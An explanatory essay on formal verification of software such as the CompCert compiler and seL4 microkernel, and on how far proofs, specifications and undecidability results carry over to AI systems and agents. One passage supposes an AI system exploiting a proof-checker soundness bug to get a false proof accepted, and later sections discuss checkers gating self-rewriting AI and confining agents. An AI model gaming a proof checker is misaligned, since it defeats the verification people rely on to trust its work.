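# What verified compilers and microkernels teach about proving the behaviour of AI systems

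## What it means to prove something about a program

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish what a computer program does. Industry first applied it to fairly small programs in fields such as transport and defence, where a fault could kill people. Around 2009, two research groups completed proofs about larger pieces of general-purpose software, the C compiler CompCert and seL4, the core of an operating system. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) lists more than thirty verified systems in use, including cryptographic libraries, an airport shuttle and software for a nuclear power station. An AI system is also software, so it is natural to want the same kind of guarantee about it. How much of the method carries over depends heavily on which part of the system the proof is about.

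### Testing and proof

The usual way to gain confidence in a program is to run it on some inputs and look at the results. Klein and colleagues, in *seL4: Formal Verification of an Operating-System Kernel* (2009), show the weakness of this with one line of C, in which x, y and z are integers:

`if (x < y) z = x/y else z = y/x`

With x = 4 and y = 2 the program takes the second branch, and with x = 8 and y = 16 it takes the first. These two tests execute all of the code without an error. Yet x = 0, y = −1 causes a division by zero in the second branch, and x = −1, y = 0 causes one in the first. Any human tester would find these cases in a single line of code, but no tester can be sure of finding every such case in a program of thousands of lines. Trying every input is impractical even for this small program, because two 32-bit integers have 2⁶⁴ combinations, which would take almost 600 years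 to test at a billion tests per second.

A proof starts with what must hold for each division to be safe. In the first branch, y must not be zero, but all that is known at that point is that x is less than y. That doesn't rule out zero, so the proof fails exactly where the bug is. It also fails because dividing the smallest 32-bit integer (−2,147,483,648) by −1 gives a result one too large to store, a problem that Klein and colleagues don't mention. If the programmer requires x and y to be positive, neither divisor can be 0 or −1. This proves that both divisions are safe for every permitted pair of inputs at once.

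One can also prove what the line computes. Integer division drops the fraction, so for positive inputs z is 1 if x equals y and 0 otherwise. This description of z is a *specification*, a precise mathematical statement of what a system may or must do. It gives the result without mentioning branches or divisions. The program never crashes, but it is useless to a programmer who wanted the ratio of the smaller number to the larger. A proof connects a program to a specification, but no proof can settle whether the specification expresses what people want. Some specifications only exclude particular faults, such as division by zero. Others cover all the relevant behaviour, and verification researchers call a proof that a program meets one of these full functional correctness.

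### Who checks the proof

A person can check the argument about x and y. The proofs about seL4 run to 1.3 million lines, according to the seL4 Foundation's *Fact Sheet*, and no person can check those reliably. Verification projects of this kind therefore use a *proof assistant*, a program in which people (and now AI models) write proofs and which checks them mechanically. The seL4 team used one called Isabelle, and the CompCert team used Rocq, known until recently as Coq. A third, Lean, is popular among mathematicians. A *machine-checked proof* is one whose every step a small checking program has accepted. The rest of the proof assistant can be large and full of bugs without doing harm, because nothing counts as proved until the small checker agrees. (Lean's developers call this checker the "kernel", which has nothing to do with the kernel of an operating system.)

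The checker has to be *sound*, meaning it must never approve something false, though it may fail to approve something true. Huang and colleagues stress that a failed proof attempt shows only that the tool could not decide, not that the program is wrong.

Proof checkers can be unsound. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem in arithmetic, and Lean accepted it because of a bug in its checker. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that a fix followed within an hour of the bug report, but that a week-old version of an independent checker had accepted the same false proof because of an unrelated bug. Paulson (2026) points out in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes the additional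 checkers that Lean began to ship with in October 2026, including one called con-leche that comes with a proof of consistency.

How much the Lean bug should worry a reader depends on where the proof came from. The bug could be reached only by bypassing the normal way of entering definitions, so an author was unlikely to hit it by honest mistake. An AI system pushed to produce a proof might exploit such a bug, but Breitner, con-leche's developer, had not seen an AI agent do so unless someone asked it to, and regarded the danger as theoretical (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) advises readers to run several tests before relying on AI-generated Lean code, and notes that in many cases nobody has yet done so systematically.

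The checker is part of the *trusted base*, which is everything the proof does not cover but that must be right for the proved guarantee to hold in reality. For the line of C above, the trusted base also includes the mathematical description of how C programs behave, the processor, and the compiler that turns the C into instructions the processor can run. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* recommends worrying about items like these before the checker, since they are much more likely to cause trouble.

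### CompCert

A compiler translates program text into instructions for a processor. An optimising compiler also rewrites the program to make it faster, and a mistake by the compiler can silently make a correct program incorrect. Xavier Leroy and colleagues built CompCert, an optimising C compiler, to rule out such mistakes. It has a machine-checked proof that the code it generates behaves according to the meaning of the source program. The proof covers only translation, so CompCert would not correct the line with x and y. The proof also gives no assurance about what a program does after an undefined operation such as a division by zero.

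Outside testing provides good evidence that CompCert's proof made a difference. Researchers testing C compilers spent about six years of processor time on CompCert, using a generator of random test programs called Csmith. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* quotes their finding that, as of early 2011, CompCert was the only compiler they had tested in which Csmith could not find errors that produce wrong code. Every other compiler had such bugs in its middle stages.

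CompCert first appeared publicly in 2008. Its developers added a verified treatment of floating-point arithmetic in 2012 and a verified parser in 2014. The project's website lists version 3.17, of February 2026, as the latest release. CompCert handles almost all of the 2011 standard for C and generates code for ARM, PowerPC, RISC-V and x86 processors. Some of the front end, which reads the source text, remains unproved. The company AbsInt sells the compiler to makers of safety-critical equipment. In early 2026 CompCert was qualified for a flight computer of the ATR 42 and 72 passenger aircraft. AbsInt's *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* explains that proofs about the source code can now replace some of the tests that aviation rules otherwise require on the compiled code.

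### seL4

A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs in the processor's privileged mode. Nothing protects the rest of the machine from a fault there, so any bug can do arbitrary damage. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code, but a microkernel contains only what has to run in privileged mode, which makes it small enough to verify. File systems, networking and device drivers run as ordinary programs that the kernel keeps apart from one another. On 29 July 2009, Klein and colleagues completed a proof that the C code of the seL4 microkernel always follows an abstract specification of the kernel's behaviour. At the time, seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code. If the proof's assumptions hold, no program running on seL4 can crash the kernel or make it run foreign code.

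Later proofs showed that seL4 can stop one program from altering another's data (integrity) or learning its secrets (confidentiality). The proofs apply only to particular configurations, although people often call seL4 "verified" without qualification. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* gives the fullest set of proofs for a 32-bit Arm version, where they reach down to the machine code. The seL4 developers compile with GCC, an ordinary compiler, and use a separate tool to prove that its output matches the C code. For 64-bit x86 processors, a proof shows that the C code follows the specification, but it omits an optimised route through the code, the "fast path", and there are no security proofs. In June 2026, Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by leaders of the verification work, announced the first correctness proof, on RISC-V, for a version that lets urgent and less urgent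 tasks share a processor safely. In August it announced the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm. Heiser (2026) notes in *seL4: Operating Systems With the Reliability of Mathematics* that the proofs still cover only a single processor core. Heiser also lists seL4's users, including the electric-car maker NIO, autonomous aircraft and national security systems.

The seL4 Foundation reports no functional-correctness defect in verified code since 2009. This is the project's own count, but the code and proofs have been public since 2014, so anyone can look for a counterexample. Over the same years, the developers found defects in every class of code that the proofs leave out. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes one that they fixed in July. On 32-bit Arm, a program with sufficient permissions could crash the whole system by asking for cache maintenance on a page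 of memory no longer in use. Verified configurations had the bug too, because the proof assumes that cache maintenance works. For the next version, the developers audited code outside the proofs, and the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* thanks the AI company Anthropic for reporting a number of the problems.

### What is different about an AI system

People designed CompCert and seL4 line by line, whereas a neural network is produced by training. It is a large numerical function that combines a list of input numbers, which might encode a text or an image, with billions of stored numbers called parameters to produce another list of numbers. In a language model, the output gives a probability for each possible next piece of text. Developers choose the general shape of the function, and a training procedure then adjusts the parameters until the outputs score well on examples and tasks, without anyone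 having written down an intended design for the result.

Once its parameters and the rules for rounding are fixed, a neural network is as exact a mathematical object as any C program, and one could prove that a piece of software computes it faithfully. Such a proof would resemble CompCert's. It would guarantee that the computer carries out what the parameters prescribe, whatever that is. It is much harder to find something worth proving about the function the network computes, because no formula defines a cat or a harmful answer, so the obvious specifications can't be written down.

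Large trained networks also lack a known set of intermediate facts on which to build a proof. For seL4, Klein and colleagues proved about 80 invariants, which are facts that remain true however long the kernel runs. One example is that the links in a two-way list always lead back to the right neighbour. The programmers had relied on facts like these when they wrote the code, so the people doing the proof knew what to look for.

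Many AI systems are also *agents*, meaning that software runs the model in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as editing a file or sending an email, and receives the result before choosing again. An agent's behaviour depends on the web pages, files and people it encounters as well as on the model, so a complete specification would have to describe those too.

A proof about an AI system may concern the network, the software around it, or the artefacts it produces, and the prospects for proof differ greatly among the three. A typical provable claim about a network is that an image classifier gives the same label to every image that differs from a given one by at most a fixed amount per pixel. Such a proof guarantees the classifier's behaviour only in a small neighbourhood of one input.

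The software around an AI agent, which might check permissions or confine the agent to certain files, is ordinary code that somebody designed, so the methods of seL4 apply to it almost directly. The seL4 proof already allows for programs that behave in any way, including maliciously, so it holds for an AI agent running on the kernel even if nobody understands the agent's network. The proof doesn't show that the agent will behave well, since an agent with permission to send email can still send a harmful one.

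Anthropic's Claude models wrote the checker con-leche and the proof that it is consistent, under what de Moura calls "heavy supervision" by Breitner. Lean's official checker then accepted the proof. That check does not depend on who wrote the code or why. But the result applies only to con-leche and does not guarantee anything about the next program Claude writes.

By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property, so anyone who wants a proof of one of these kinds must first decide whether it is possible. They must then state the claim exactly and restrict the system until the claim can be proved. For the proof itself, CompCert and seL4 both relied on refinement, which means showing that a more abstract description allows everything the detailed system can do. With that method, one can turn to the network, then the software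 that confines it, and then its output, where much depends on how much effort a proof takes. The last step is to list what is still taken on trust and attack it.

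## Deciding whether a proof is possible at all

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, rules out much less than it may seem to. People who think that nobody can verify an AI system often cite it, and it does apply to AI systems, since they are programs. But it also applies to CompCert and seL4, and both have been verified.

### Rice's theorem

Every program computes a function from inputs to outputs, which is undefined on any input that makes the program run forever. Let S be a set of computable functions, such as those that never output a certain forbidden text, and suppose that some computable functions belong to S and others don't. Then, by Rice's theorem, no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always answer, correctly and in finite time, whether the program's function belongs to S. The theorem applies only to what programs compute. Properties of their text,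 such as its length, can be easy to decide.

The proof relies on Alan Turing's earlier result that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually halts. If some program H could do this, one could write another program that runs H on its own text and then does the opposite of what H predicts, so H would be wrong about it.

Now take any program M and any input w, and build a new program Q that works as follows:

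1. Q ignores its own input and runs M on w, hiding any output.
2. If M halts, Q outputs the forbidden text.

Given any program M and input w, anyone can build a program Q that misbehaves exactly if M halts on w, without understanding M. An algorithm that could tell whether any given program ever misbehaves could therefore also tell whether any M halts on any w, which no algorithm can do.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the general version, which changes only the second step. A program that always runs forever computes the function with no outputs. If that function is outside S, pick a function q in S and let Q's second step apply q to Q's own input. Q then computes q if M halts and has no outputs otherwise, so its function is in S exactly when M halts. If the function with no outputs is in S, as it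 is for "never misbehaves", pick a q outside S instead. Q's function is then in S exactly when M does not halt. In both cases, an algorithm that decides membership in S would also decide whether M halts.

### What the theorem leaves open

Rice's theorem rules out a single algorithm that correctly decides a non-trivial property of behaviour for every program. It can still be possible to prove that one particular program has that property. The seL4 team, for example, had to show only that their kernel follows its specification.

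Some correct programs can't be proved correct in a given proof system. For example, a program could search for a contradiction in a proof assistant's logic and misbehave if it finds one. If the logic is consistent, the program never misbehaves. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent logic that covers basic arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so the proof assistant can't prove that this program is safe. Every sound proof system fails to prove some safe programs safe. Otherwise, one could decide whether any given program misbehaves, which is impossible, by running it while searching through all possible proofs until either it misbehaved or a proof of its safety turned up. Software engineers seldom need to worry about this, because a programmer usually has a reason to think a program works, and the proof can follow that reason.

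A checker can also handle every program if it may return "don't know". For example, a checker could approve a program only if every divisor in it is a nonzero constant. This checker always finishes, and it never approves a program that divides by zero. But it would reject the line of C that divides x by y or y by x, even where the programmer has required both to be positive. A better checker would reject fewer correct programs, but by Rice's theorem no sound checker that always finishes can approve them all.

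Xavier Leroy reached this conclusion about compilers while developing CompCert. Instead of proving a compiler correct, one can run a validator, a second program that compares each piece of compiled code with its source. Leroy pointed out that the equivalence of two programs is undecidable in general. (Q, for instance, is equivalent to a program that loops forever exactly when M never halts.) A validator must therefore reject any code it can't show to be equivalent to its source, including some that is correct. Leroy's definition of a verified compiler similarly allows the compiler to report an error instead of producing correct code. A compiler that always reported an error would count as verified, though it would be useless. Leroy relied on ordinary testing to show that CompCert succeeds on the programs people want to compile.

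Finally, programmers can write a program and its proof together, and change the program where the proof gets stuck. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, propose something like this for AI. Developers would start from a few components that provably have the desired property and combine them only by operations that provably preserve it, so all of the infinitely many systems they could build this way would have the property. CompCert's proof has a similar structure. Leroy and colleagues proved each stage of the compiler correct separately, which implies that the stages are correct when run in sequence.

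### Networks with a fixed input size

A simple neural network performs the same number of additions, multiplications and other basic operations on every input, so it always halts. If its inputs are L bits long, there are only 2ᴸ of them, so one could in principle run the network on each and check the output, provided that a formula exists for judging it. Melo and colleagues note that this makes the network's properties decidable, though not in any practical sense.

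A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels with 8 bits per pixel, a common format for pictures of handwritten digits, contains 6,272 bits. That gives 2⁶²⁷² possible images, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸, and testing them all at a billion per second would take more than 10¹⁸⁷¹ years. Testing every prompt to a language model is also infeasible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 pieces of text allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts that are a thousand pieces long.

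A proof doesn't have to go through the inputs one at a time, so these numbers don't show that verifying a network is hopeless. Complexity theory can tell us how hard it is in the worst case. A problem is in the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and a fast algorithm for any one of them would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly. Nobody knows whether P equals NP.

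Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Exact verification means deciding whether any input within given limits makes the network's output violate given limits. Each unit in these networks computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise.

A short construction shows why this is hard. It starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. The question in 3-SAT is whether one can set some variables to true or false so that every clause in a list is true, where a clause looks like "a or not b or c". To turn this into a question about a network, give the network one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. For the clause above, compute

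1 − max(0, b − a − c)

If the inputs are all 0 or 1, this is 0 when the clause is false (a = 0, b = 1, c = 0) and 1 otherwise. To discourage values in between, the network also computes each input's distance from ½, which for a is max(0, a − ½) + max(0, ½ − a) and reaches ½ only if a is 0 or 1. The network outputs the sum of all these terms. With n variables and m clauses, the output can reach m + n/2 if and only if some setting of the variables makes every clause true. Anyone who could always decide quickly whether a ReLU network's output stays below a given number could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

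A single bad input is enough to show that a network violates a property, but there may be no comparably short proof that a network satisfies one. If short proofs existed for all networks that satisfy their properties, NP would equal a related class called co-NP, which theorists generally doubt.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and the network above was constructed only to be hard to verify. The networks that people want to verify may be easier. Practical methods also often give up exactness by calculating bounds on what each layer can output, and they return "unknown" if the bounds are too loose.

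### What changed in October 2026

Until recently, the Exponential Time Hypothesis gave a reason to think that exact verification takes exponential time in the worst case. The hypothesis was that, for some positive constant c, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps on n variables. The construction above has one input for each variable, so the hypothesis implied that exact verification takes time exponential in the number of inputs.

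AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis in October 2026. According to Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm without human input. The exponent in the running time of OpenAI's algorithm grows slightly more slowly than n, roughly as n · log log n / √(log n). Lower bounds that depend on the hypothesis have lost their support, but as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), they may still be true.

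The new algorithm doesn't make it easier to verify networks in practice. Fortnow points out that it gives nothing new for some other NP problems, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The same is probably true of networks, since a translation would need variables for all the arithmetic as well as for the inputs. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the fastest version of OpenAI's algorithm is just an exhaustive search unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

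NP-completeness does not depend on the hypothesis, so the result of Katz and colleagues stands. P versus NP also remains open. In November Anthropic published a proof that two algebraic counterparts of P and NP differ, but Fortnow writes in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the proof provides no technique for the original question. A fast exact method for all ReLU networks is therefore still conceivable, though it would mean that P equals NP.

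### Agents with memory and tools

Undecidability returns once a network becomes part of an agent. Suppose an agent can run programs and store unlimited files, and its folder contains a program M with an instruction to run M and send an email when M halts. If the agent follows the instruction, it will send the email if and only if M halts. So no algorithm can decide, for every set of starting files, whether the agent will ever send an email. This is true however small and simple the network is, provided it can follow the instruction.

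Melo and colleagues similarly point out that a single response from a language model always ends if the software limits its length, but a program that calls the model repeatedly may never stop. They therefore recommend building halting into the system, for instance with a counter that forces it into a final state after a fixed number of steps. They argue that this makes alignment and other properties decidable.

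This works only if the inputs are limited as well. Consider a program that takes a number n, runs M for n steps, and misbehaves if M has halted by then. It halts on every input, yet it misbehaves on some input exactly if M halts, so the question of whether it ever misbehaves is still undecidable in general. Limiting both the running time and the inputs does make the question decidable, but an image classifier already meets both conditions, and it has 10¹⁸⁸⁸ inputs to check. (Real computers have finite memory, so every question about them is decidable in this weak sense.)

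It is also possible to prove things about a system that never halts. An operating-system kernel should run for as long as the machine is on, so the seL4 team proved invariants. One could prove in the same way that the software around an agent never sends an email without permission, even if the agent runs forever. Limiting an agent's running time may be a sensible precaution, but it does little to make a proof easier.

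### Arguments that alignment is unverifiable

Melo and colleagues apply Rice's theorem to alignment, which they define by a judge function that labels each input-output pair as acceptable or not. The theorem implies that no algorithm can decide for an arbitrary AI model whether all of its outputs are acceptable, so they want developers to build alignment into the architecture instead of trying to establish it afterwards. They acknowledge that defining the judge function is the main difficulty in practice.

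Gumbau Mezquita argues that no AI system can be both fully general and verifiably safe over time. The paper accepts that exhaustive search could in principle settle whether a fixed, finite system is safe. It argues that this approach can't be extended to all possible finite hardware, because by Trakhtenbrot's theorem no algorithm can decide whether a logical statement holds in every finite structure. The objection matters little if a proof can be limited to specific hardware, as the seL4 proofs are.

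The more interesting argument is about AI systems that rewrite their own code. Gumbau Mezquita proves that, for certain kinds of rewriting, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next rewrite will leave the program's safety unchanged. The proof simply applies Rice's theorem to this property instead of to safety itself. Gumbau Mezquita then infers that a system's behaviour must have stopped changing before developers can certify that it will remain safe.

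The fact that no algorithm works for every program doesn't imply that no proof works for a particular one, whether that program is seL4 or one that rewrites itself. For example, a program could output the squares of the numbers up to n and keep rewriting itself to cover one more number. Its behaviour would never stop changing, but a simple induction proves that it would only ever output squares. A more capable system could be allowed to install a new version of itself only if a fixed checker, which it cannot alter, accepts a proof that the new version is safe. If the checker is sound, every later version will be safe too. Gumbau Mezquita discusses this kind of scheme and objects that the system would have to wait for the checks and forgo safe changes whose proofs are too complex. Those drawbacks could be serious, but they don't make a proof impossible.

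The paper also shows that if a verifier looks at only finitely many inputs and outputs, some unsafe system will always pass, namely one that behaves well on only those inputs. This is a good argument against relying on tests alone. But Gumbau Mezquita applies it to every verifier that finishes in finite time, on the grounds that none can inspect infinitely many inputs. A verifier that reads the code doesn't have to inspect every input. For example, if a program's only instruction is to return 0, one can prove what it does on all inputs without running it.

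Gumbau Mezquita also argues that an AI can't solve the problem by supervising another AI, because an adequate supervisor would have to be just as general and so just as hard to verify. But checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so a small fixed program can check proofs written by a far more capable system.

In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove that no AI system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at the same time. The result depends heavily on their definitions. A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, although it may decline to answer. It is trusted if people assume it is safe. It is an AGI if it has some chance of solving every problem a human can provably solve.

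Panigrahy and Sharan's proof resembles Turing's. Suppose that an AI system A judges whether programs always halt, and that A itself always halts and gives the same answer every time. Let G be a program that runs A on G's own text. If A answers that G always halts, G loops forever, and otherwise G stops at once. A safe system can't answer that G always halts, because G would then loop forever and the answer would be false. So G halts. Anyone who trusts A can prove this, but A can never give that answer. They also cover systems that behave randomly or may not halt, and prove similar results for planning and for finding paths through networks of connected points.

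A answers "don't know" here, as any sound checker sometimes must. The question is also unusual because it refers to A. A second system could correctly answer that G halts, and a person couldn't answer correctly either if a program waited for that person's prediction and then did the opposite. I see no reason to think that failing on questions like this would make an AI system noticeably less useful. Panigrahy and Sharan note that the result doesn't rule out systems that are safe, trusted and general in looser senses, which could be enough for many applications.

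### Designing systems so that they can be verified

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who advocates provably safe AI, answers arguments from the halting problem by saying that nobody needs to verify arbitrary software, because engineers can design their systems to be verifiable. This seems right for conventional software, and CompCert and seL4 are the best evidence for it.

The reply applies less clearly to trained networks, since nobody designs their parameters. Omohundro may not have meant it to cover them. When another researcher asked whether one could prove that something like a human brain would always act safely, Omohundro answered that the goal was to protect infrastructure against attacks by AI.

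For the reply to apply to a trained network, the property must hold for a reason that doesn't depend on luck in training. The easiest case is a design that guarantees the property whatever the parameters are. Melo and colleagues give the example of a classifier whose output should be a probability. If the last step applies a function whose values always lie between 0 and 1, the output will too, and one can prove this without knowing anything about the rest of the network. The proof doesn't show whether the probability is accurate.

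If the property depends on the parameters, developers need a sound checker that can handle a network of the relevant size in a reasonable time. They will probably also have to train the network to be easier to check, and it must still be good enough to use. Any further training changes the parameters, so it requires a new proof. For an agent, developers must also find invariants that cover its memory and tools, unless they design the surrounding software so that the property holds whatever the network outputs.

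All of this assumes that someone can write the property down, which can be hard even for ordinary software. As a critic of Omohundro's position pointed out, one can state and prove that a program never writes outside its own memory, but it is much harder to state that its ordinary-looking messages will never trigger an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet.

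## Stating exactly what is to be proved

Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, warns in *The Proof* that a formal proof establishes exactly what people have stated, which may differ from what they meant. The specifications of seL4 and CompCert both leave out things that users care about. Nobody knows how to state many of the claims that people most want to prove about AI systems.

### What seL4's specification covers

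The abstract specification of seL4 describes every call that a program can make to the kernel, including the results it may return and how it may change the kernel's state. In 2009 the specification was about 4,900 lines long. It is exact about all behaviour visible to programs, including the format of arguments and the errors that the kernel must return for bad ones. It represents the kernel's internal data as sets, lists and trees, where the C code uses pointers and packed bits.

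The specification also leaves some choices open. When the kernel decides what to run next, it may pick any thread (a running program or part of one) that is ready, or the idle thread, which does nothing. Klein and colleagues put the scheduling rule, under which threads take turns by priority, in a second, more detailed specification. This keeps the abstract specification simple, but a kernel that always picked the idle thread would satisfy it. A proof that an urgent program gets its share of the processor therefore needs a more detailed specification.

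Choices that a specification leaves open can also leak secrets. Suppose two threads are ready and the kernel uses one bit of another program's password to decide which runs first. The specification allows either order, so the kernel is functionally correct, but a program that observes the order learns the bit. The seL4 team had to remove such choices from the specification before they could prove confidentiality.

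Functional correctness rules out many faults that are not listed in the specification. C code that writes past the end of an array has no defined meaning, and the proof has to show that every memory access in the kernel has a defined meaning. The kernel therefore cannot have buffer overflows or, for similar reasons, null-pointer errors or arithmetic overflows. The team also proved that every kernel call finishes, although a badly written driver or application can still freeze.

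Klein and colleagues point out in *seL4* that they had not proved the kernel secure. "Secure" would first need a formal definition, which depends on the application, and the security of a whole system also depends on the people in it. Later proofs supplied two such definitions, integrity and confidentiality. Trustworthy Systems notes that the confidentiality proof covers only leaks through data the kernel stores. A program might still infer a secret from how long an operation takes, because the proof's model doesn't include time.

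### What CompCert's specification covers

CompCert's correctness theorem is short. Suppose the compiler turns a source program S into assembly code C without reporting an error, and S never performs an undefined operation. Then

every observable behaviour of C is a behaviour that the C language allows for S.

An observable behaviour consists of the program's inputs and outputs, in order, and whether the program stops. Most of the specification consists of the definitions this statement relies on, which give the formal meaning of C and of each processor's assembly language. As in seL4, the specification leaves some choices open. For example, C doesn't fix whether f or g runs first in `f() + g()`, so the compiler may choose.

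CompCert's theorem would still hold if compiled programs ran a hundred times slower than they should, or if the compiler rejected every program. Programmers sometimes write cryptographic code that takes the same time whatever the secret key is, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the compiled code will keep this property. Other researchers later proved that a modified version of the compiler preserves it.

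### A specification that is too weak

Sorting is a simple example of how a specification can go wrong. Someone who wants to verify a sorting program might require that the output is in order:

out[i] ≤ out[j] whenever i < j

Suppose a sorting program is required only to return a list in order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty list has no two elements out of order. Requiring the output to be as long as the input doesn't help much, since a program could return the right number of zeros. Even if the output must also contain the same values as the input, a program that turns 2, 1, 1 into 1, 2, 2 meets all of these conditions.

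The usual specification for a sorting program requires the output to be in order and to contain every value exactly as often as the input does. For a list of numbers, this determines the output completely. But a program that sorts bank transactions by date can meet the specification and still reorder two transactions from the same day, which could affect overdraft fees. The specification also sets no limit on how long the program may take.

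### Testing a specification

One common fault is vacuity. A theorem of the form "for every input that satisfies A, the program does B" is true of every program if no input satisfies A. For the line of C that divides x by y or y by x, a careless author might require both x > y and y > x, and could then prove anything about the result. Proving that some realistic input satisfies A guards against this. It also helps to look for the simplest program that meets the specification, such as the one that returns an empty list. Vacuous conditions occur even in serious work, including a project on containing AI agents that a later section covers.

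Another way to test a specification is to break the program deliberately and check whether it still satisfies the specification. If a sorting program that loses duplicates still passes, the specification is too weak. With an automatic verifier, this check only requires rerunning the tool on the broken program. In a proof assistant, even a harmless change to a program often breaks the old proof, so a failed proof is weak evidence that the specification excludes the fault. A proof that the broken program violates the specification on a particular input is better evidence.

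Some specifications can be run. The seL4 team wrote a prototype of the kernel in Haskell, a programming language close to mathematics, and ran ordinary programs on it in a simulator. They then imported the prototype into Isabelle as the more detailed specification. CompCert comes with an interpreter that executes C programs according to its formal definition of C, so people can compare the results with what they expect.

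Attempting the proof also tests the specification. Klein and colleagues report in *seL4* that the first stage of the proof led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the detailed one. Roughly half of these changes corrected errors in the algorithms or design, such as missing checks on user input, and the rest only made the proof easier.

None of this will find a requirement that nobody thought of. To find one, someone who knows what the system is for has to read the theorem and every definition it depends on. This takes a minute for a sorting program, but few of the people who rely on seL4 will ever read the thousands of lines of Isabelle in its specification. Shorter theorems about the specification help because they are easier to check against what the system is for. A system designer can judge whether "no program can change data without permission" is the right requirement,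 and the integrity proof shows that the long specification implies this requirement.

### Rules about an agent's actions

The easiest claims to state about AI systems concern the actions of an agent. For example:

For every payment above £1,000, an authorised person approved that payment before the agent sent it.

Software can record each payment's amount and whether it was approved, so the rule has an exact meaning that doesn't depend on what the agent was thinking. It still has faults under the tests above. An agent could send £5,000 as five payments of £1,000, each within the limit. A better rule would limit the total that the agent can send to anyone in a day without approval. Neither rule requires the approver to understand the payment, and an agent that never pays anyone satisfies both.

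### Numerical rules for a network

One can also state rules about a network directly if its inputs and outputs are physical quantities. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. An experimental version uses 45 small neural networks. Each network takes five numbers: the distance and direction of another aircraft, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network produces five scores, one for "clear of conflict" and one for each of four turns, and the system advises the option with the lowest score.

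In 2017 Katz and colleagues published ten properties that these networks should have. According to the third, a network must not advise "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is straight ahead and flying towards one's own. In Vehicle, a specification language for neural networks, it looks roughly like this:

```
@network
acasXu : Vector Rat 5 -> Vector Rat 5

@property
property3 : Bool
property3 = forall x .
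  validInput x and directlyAhead x and movingTowards x =>
    not (minimalScore clearOfConflict x)
```

The first declaration introduces the network as a function from five rational numbers to five others. The property covers every input x that meets the conditions, which the author defines elsewhere in the file. "Directly ahead", for instance, means a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet and an angle of at most 0.06 radians to either side. Vehicle can pass the property to an automatic network verifier and make the result available in a proof assistant. It also helps with unit conversion, because the networks take rescaled numbers instead of feet and radians, and a mistake in the conversion would produce a proof about the wrong inputs.

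Property 3 is precise but provides little assurance about collisions. It applies only when the aircraft are flying towards each other, each at 960 feet per second or more, and would meet in less than a second. Even the sharpest turn the system can advise, 3 degrees per second, would move an aircraft only about 20 feet sideways in that time. The property also permits a turn in either direction. A proof that the aircraft stay apart would have to state how they move and cover a whole sequence of advice.

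### Robustness near a given input

For an image classifier, the usual claim is robustness near a given image x:

class(x′) = class(x) for every x′ such that |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

Here class(x) is the label the network gives to x, and ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel. The formula is exact and doesn't depend on a definition of a cat. But it doesn't require the label to be correct, so a network that labels every image a cat is robust by this definition. It also covers only changes of at most ε to each pixel, and moving a picture sideways by one pixel can change many pixel values by far more than that.

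Robustness is harder to specify for text. Adding the word "not" to a sentence is a small edit, but it should change the answer. It is more sensible to require that the answer stay the same when words are replaced with synonyms, though someone then has to supply the list of synonyms.

### How often a model fails

For a language model, it is often more realistic to claim that failures are rare than that they never happen. Such a claim has the form

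P(the answer to a random prompt from D is bad) ≤ p

where D is a distribution of prompts. Both D and "bad" need exact definitions. If the prompts are independent samples from D, one can then support the claim statistically. About 3,000 answers with no failures give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%, since a model with a higher rate would pass such a test less than 5% of the time.

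Lumos (2026) is a language for writing specifications of this kind. The user stores pieces of prompts in a graph and writes a short program that draws a random part of the graph, builds a prompt from it and checks the answer. For example, a graph of facts might link films to their directors and directors to their birthplaces. The program could pick a film, ask where its director was born, and compare the answer with the graph. A statistical tool then bounds the probability of a wrong answer. Lumos found that Qwen-VL, a model that takes images as well as text, gave incorrect and unsafe answers at least 90% of the time in scenes of right turns in the rain.

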